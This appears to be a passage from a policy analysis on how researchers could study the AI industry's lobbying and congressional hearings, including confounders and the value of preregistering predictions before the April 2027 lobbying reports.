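Researchers will also be able to study future hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for signs that industry's framing of AI had shaped the discussion. The new committees could also subpoena several developers' internal estimates of what a test costs. Researchers could then check whether companies exaggerate less when a rival is likely to contradict them.

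Researchers cannot learn how competition affects lobbying from the new Congress alone, because the election did not change the number of developers. If lobbying spending rises in 2027, the threat of regulation will be the obvious explanation. If President Trump vetoes a bill, researchers may not be able to tell whether companies persuaded him or he would have vetoed it anyway. If companies accept strict terms, the cause could be divisions among them, public alarm or the new majority.

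The first quarterly lobbying reports on the new Congress are due on 20 April 2027. Researchers who publish their coding and predictions before then can show that they did not fit them to the spending figures.
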